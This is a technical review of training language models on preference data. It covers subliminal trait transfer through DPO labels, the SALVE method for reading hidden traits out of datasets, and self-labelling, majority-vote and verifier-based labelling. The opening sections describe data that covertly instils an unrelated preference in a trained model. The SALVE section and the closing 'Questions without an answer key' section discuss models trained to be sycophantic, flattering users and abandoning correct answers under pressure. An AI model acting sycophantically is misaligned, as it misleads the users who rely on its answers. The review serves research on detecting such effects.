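When the model being trained writes both responses, differences between generators can't pass on a trait. The labels still might. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, gave a judge a liking for one animal and had it choose between number sequences written by a neutral model. They trained that model on the choices with DPO, then gave it multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. As a check, they trained a second copy with every label reversed. The table gives the change in preference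 for the judge's animal, compared with a model trained on a neutral judge's choices:

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 |

A judge model's preference for cats or lions passed to a model trained on the judge's choices between strings of numbers, but there was almost no effect for pandas. Both models were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, a setting in which earlier work had found such transfer to be strongest.

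These labels were unusually informative. The researchers computed the choices from the judge's internal probabilities instead of asking for a verdict, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring of five sequences. Each prompt therefore had 20 possible outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits of information, although the paper describes the channel as carrying a single bit.

In a follow-up, the judge compared two sequences and its stated choice became the label, as in normal AI labelling. The effect was then weak or went the wrong way. When the judge's preference came only from its instructions, for all three animals the model trained on its labels preferred the judge's animal less than the model trained on reversed labels did. Results were mixed when the judge had been trained to have the preference.

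According to the paper's abstract, the effect also grows over repeated rounds of training. It did with SFT, but with DPO the difference between normal and reversed labels shrank in the second round for every animal. So labels can carry an unrelated trait under favourable conditions, but there is little evidence so far that an ordinary AI judge transmits one this way.

### Turning hidden traits into readable text

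If individual pairs look harmless, a developer needs to test the dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues developed a method for this called SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization). Without changing the model's weights, it searches for the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) that makes the original model fit the dataset best. A prompt that fits well is a readable summary of what training on the data would teach.

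SALVE starts by optimising vectors because searching directly over words works badly. A language model converts each input token into a vector, and SALVE adjusts a set of such vectors to minimise the training loss. It then prompts the same model to state its system prompt in words. The model generates one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the versions with the lowest loss on a sample of the data.

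The first test used number sequences written by models told to love a certain animal. SALVE's text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also starts with vectors succeeded in 17, and seven other prompt-search methods succeeded in none. SALVE often found the animal even in datasets that didn't change the model trained on them, so finding a trait in a dataset doesn't always mean that training will transfer it.

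The search did much worse when the preference came from a change to the generator's hidden vectors instead of a written instruction. Only 22 of 108 runs then named the animal. In another 36, the search found text that named the animal but selected something else, usually because a more generic prompt fitted the data better.

For preference pairs, SALVE minimises the DPO loss. The researchers applied it to the pairs selected for sycophancy, with three runs on each of five models. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and guessed five behaviours that the data might instil, and a judge checked whether sycophancy was among them. Across all 15 runs, the auditor succeeded 62% of the time. Every model had at least one run with a success rate of 80% or more, but four runs scored zero, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which runs to trust. On random pairs, the recovered prompts were almost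 always generic. Recovered prompts can also include invented content, such as the unrelated judgements about carbohydrates in one sycophantic prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to carry a trait. The Olmo 3 pairs would be a harder case, because a short prompt captures only a dataset's most prominent effects, and the most prominent effect of these pairs may be better answers. The word "sycophantic" may also be too broad to help. When Blank and colleagues instructed Olmo 3's SFT model to be extremely sycophantic, the rate at which it changed correct answers rose by only 0.8 points. An instruction to yield to social pressure raised the rate by 16 points. Even a recovered prompt that describes the model as sycophantic would therefore be a poor guide to whether it will drop a correct answer under pressure.

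## Pairs labelled by the model itself or by automatic checks

A DPO-trained model contains a reward function, so it can rank its own responses. If those rankings were good enough, developers could keep making new preference pairs without an outside labeller. For tasks with a right answer, a program can also label the pairs.

### What a model's own ranking can add

Suppose DPO has turned the reference policy into a new policy, π₁, with implicit reward r(y) = β log( π₁(y)/ref(y) ). Let π₁ write new responses, label the pairs with the probabilities that r predicts, and run DPO again with π₁ as the reference. The formula for the optimal policy gives

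π₂(y) = constant × π₁(y) × exp(r(y)/β) = constant × π₁(y)² / ref(y)

The ratio of π₂ to π₁ equals the ratio of π₁ to ref, apart from a constant, so the second round repeats the first. Training once on the original labels with half the β would give the same policy.

In the earlier example with three responses, C rose from 20% to 53% in the first round. A second, self-labelled round would raise it to 80%. If C were a false claim that the labellers liked, its probability would rise just as quickly.

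A real network also applies what it has learned to other prompts, so self-labelling can extend a preference to them as well as strengthen it. But if the reward scores a wrong response above a right one, self-labelling marks the wrong response as better and so can't correct the error.

### DICE

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested self-labelling with a method called DICE. It starts from a model that has been through DPO once, and each round has five steps:

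1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them, using the log-ratio between the current policy and the one before it.
3. A penalty proportional to length lowers the scores of long responses. A search sets its strength so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
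5. DPO trains the policy on a mixture of these pairs and original ones, with the current policy as the new reference.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round with Zephyr 7B:

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first DPO stage | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Self-labelled pairs, no length penalty | 13.3% | 15.4% |
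| Self-labelled pairs with length penalty | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| The same, half replaced by original pairs | 19.0% | 17.7% |

Without the penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and the length-controlled score hardly changed. The implicit reward had a length bias that could not be detected from the reward itself, and researchers who already knew about the bias corrected it. The raw win rate did rise without the penalty, so sharpening alone made the responses more appealing to the judge.

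After two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled score reached 20.7%, and the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. This put the Llama model ahead of Google's Gemini Pro on the leaderboard in 2024.

The paper describes the first DPO stage as using human preference data, but the experiments used UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so the preferences still came from outside the models being trained. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the AlpacaEval results, so part of the gain may come from matching the GPT-4 family's preferences more closely. This can't explain the whole gain, because both models also improved on Arena-Hard with a Mistral model as judge.

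DICE's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, against 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. The policy itself had written these responses, and the pairs came from DICE's own dataset, which favours pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. These conditions may explain why the implicit reward did well here, even though implicit rewards rank paraphrases poorly.

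### The model as its own judge

A model can also judge its own responses when prompted to, and judging may draw on knowledge it doesn't use when writing. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used such judgements to train Llama 2 70B. The model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times, with a maximum score of five. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO.

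The researchers used human preferences before the first round. They had a fine-tuned model write evaluations of responses that people had ranked, and kept 1,630 evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. They then trained the model on these and 3,200 human-written demonstrations.

| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
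| Demonstrations only | 65.1% | Not reported | Not reported | 50.7% |
| With evaluation examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| After one DPO round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two DPO rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The human-filtered evaluations improved the judge by 13.6 points, and the two self-labelled rounds added 3.0. Responses more than doubled in length, and accuracy on school mathematics fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. Training also relied on other models, with Llama 2-Chat writing the new prompts and Claude 2's comparisons determining when each run stopped.

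*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process sharpening. A model's own score can track quality even when the model seldom produces its highest-scoring responses, and training then makes it produce them more often. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the score is the response's log-probability. A perfect fit to its DPO-style loss squares the odds between any two responses. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and the only alternative 40%, the first answer rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two, whether or not it is correct.

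### How many rounds help

Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds of DICE, and Yuan and colleagues also expected their gains to level off. One reason is that the training signal weakens. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected responses grow more alike over the rounds. The two halves of the DPO gradient then nearly cancel. The paper's remedy is to take the two responses from different stages of training.

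Another problem is that training changes how the model judges answers as well as how it writes them. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B in a safety task, with GPT-5 as the standard of correctness. The model's judgements initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then flipped some of its correct judgements. When this lowered agreement to about 81%, the gain shrank to 0.3 points, and at 72% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points.

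Very little of that fall came directly from the wrong labels. The first update lowered quality by about half a point. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 when the researchers froze it. The threshold varied with the model and the task, so 80% agreement isn't a general safety limit.

### An outside judge for fresh responses

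In online DPO, as Mistral used it for Ministral 3, a separate model labels the policy's new responses. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes OAIF, a 2024 version in which another language model picks the better of two responses to each prompt.

An outside judge may correct the policy's errors because it can rank responses differently from the policy's own reward, but it adds its own biases. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compared self-judging with an outside judge for LLaVA 1.6 7B, a model that answers questions about images. Self-judging could improve the model's overall performance, but a 34-billion-parameter judge from the same family gave more consistent gains across benchmarks.

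### Labels from answers and tests

For some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with an automatic check. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer, and five reach it. Each of the five can be paired, as the chosen response, with any of the three wrong ones, which gives 15 possible pairs. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the problem yields no pairs. For code, a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

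He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out that checking is often much easier than solving. A proof assistant can take seconds to check a proof that took years to find, and a computer can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points. Such checks don't get worse as the policy changes, so they can reject an answer even when the model gives it a probability close to 1.

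An automatic check labels a response only on what the check measures. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test but fail on an untested input. Someone also has to supply the reference answers or write the tests, unless the task itself includes a rule for checking responses.

### Majority votes

Without an answer key, a developer can have the model solve each problem many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this method with online DPO in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Responses that give the most common answer become the chosen responses, and the rest become the rejected ones.

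More samples make the vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate, so a strong majority doesn't show that the label is right. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PC-Dr.DPO, makes smaller updates when the vote is close. A selection of its results, with an earlier majority-vote method, TTRL, for comparison:

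| Model | Benchmark | Before training | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 63.5% | 70.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5% | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 29.6% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 0.3% | Collapsed | Collapsed |

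The clearest gains are on benchmarks where the model was already right fairly often. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a model that solved one problem in every sample and never solved the others would score 3.3%. After training, the model may have given the same answer each time.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Training on a wrong majority answer makes it more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. The paper's remedy is to give more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an external tool.

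*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) finds a further problem in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scales rewards within each group of samples. If a share f of the samples gives the answer that wins the vote, each of them is reinforced in proportion to √((1 − f)/f). This factor is 2 when 20% agree and 0.5 when 80% agree, so each winning sample is reinforced more when agreement is weaker. The paper's method gives no positive label when the votes are scattered, which guards against answers that win by chance but not against a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

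### When wrong votes cancel

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. At first the model did as well as one trained on true answers. Later its samples increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of votes, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases.

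Another of their experiments seems to contradict the sharpening argument. They trained the model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and its scores on two other sets of competition problems still rose. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how wrong labels can do so little harm. Each update sums the gradients from many prompts, and in a typical batch a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. Errors that differ from prompt to prompt largely cancel, while the effects that correct labels share add up.

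A test of this flipped correct labels in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the original one. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. With the same share flipped by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the new and original updates fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions. With 31% flipped by that rule, the update pointed slightly away from the original. Length bias is this kind of shared error, which helps explain why DICE needed a penalty for it.

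They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes as labels and tested it on 134 hard problems left out of training. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them, and training corrected 13, about three times as many as expected from chance variation between samples. Training on self-labelled problems can therefore correct errors on other problems. On the full MATH-500 benchmark, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

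Wilson and colleagues used GRPO, so the result may not carry over fully to DPO, which gives extra weight to pairs that the model's implicit reward ranks opposite to their labels. A few true labels may help with errors that don't cancel out. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), adding true answers for selected problems where the majority answer was wrong made collapse much less severe. The most effective selection method required knowing the true answers in advance, so it shows what is possible, but a developer without an answer key couldn't use it.

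### Questions without an answer key

He et al. note that voting requires extracting an answer from each response and comparing it with the others, which is not possible for many general tasks. A blunt explanation of a medical result and a gentle one can both be correct, so a fact check would pass both. A program can enforce a 100-word limit, but someone has to decide that users want short answers.

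A vote can't settle a contested matter of value either. If a model takes one side of a moral question in 60% of its samples, training on the majority pushes it towards taking that side every time. The 60% reflects its earlier training, and no fact makes the other 40% wrong. Errors of tone probably wouldn't cancel out across prompts as wrong answers to separate problems do, because a model that flatters users probably does so on many subjects. For these preferences, developers still need labels from people or from a judge that has learned from people.

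### Choosing which outside labels to keep

The implicit reward can still reduce the number of outside labels used in training. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, computed the reward margin of every pair in four datasets with an existing DPO model. They kept the 10% with the smallest margins and used them to train a different model, Tulu 3 8B after SFT. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

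| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest margins, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset each time, but a random tenth came close, so redundancy in the data accounts for much of the saving. For explicit reward models, the full dataset gave higher overall accuracy in three of the four cases.

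Qi and colleagues describe the selected pairs as hard for the model to tell apart. However, they rank margins by signed value, so a margin of −3 comes before one of 0, and the method first picks the pairs whose labels disagree most with the implicit reward. This keeps labels that could correct the reward, but also any that are wrong. DICE, by contrast, always labels its new pairs to agree with its length-adjusted reward.
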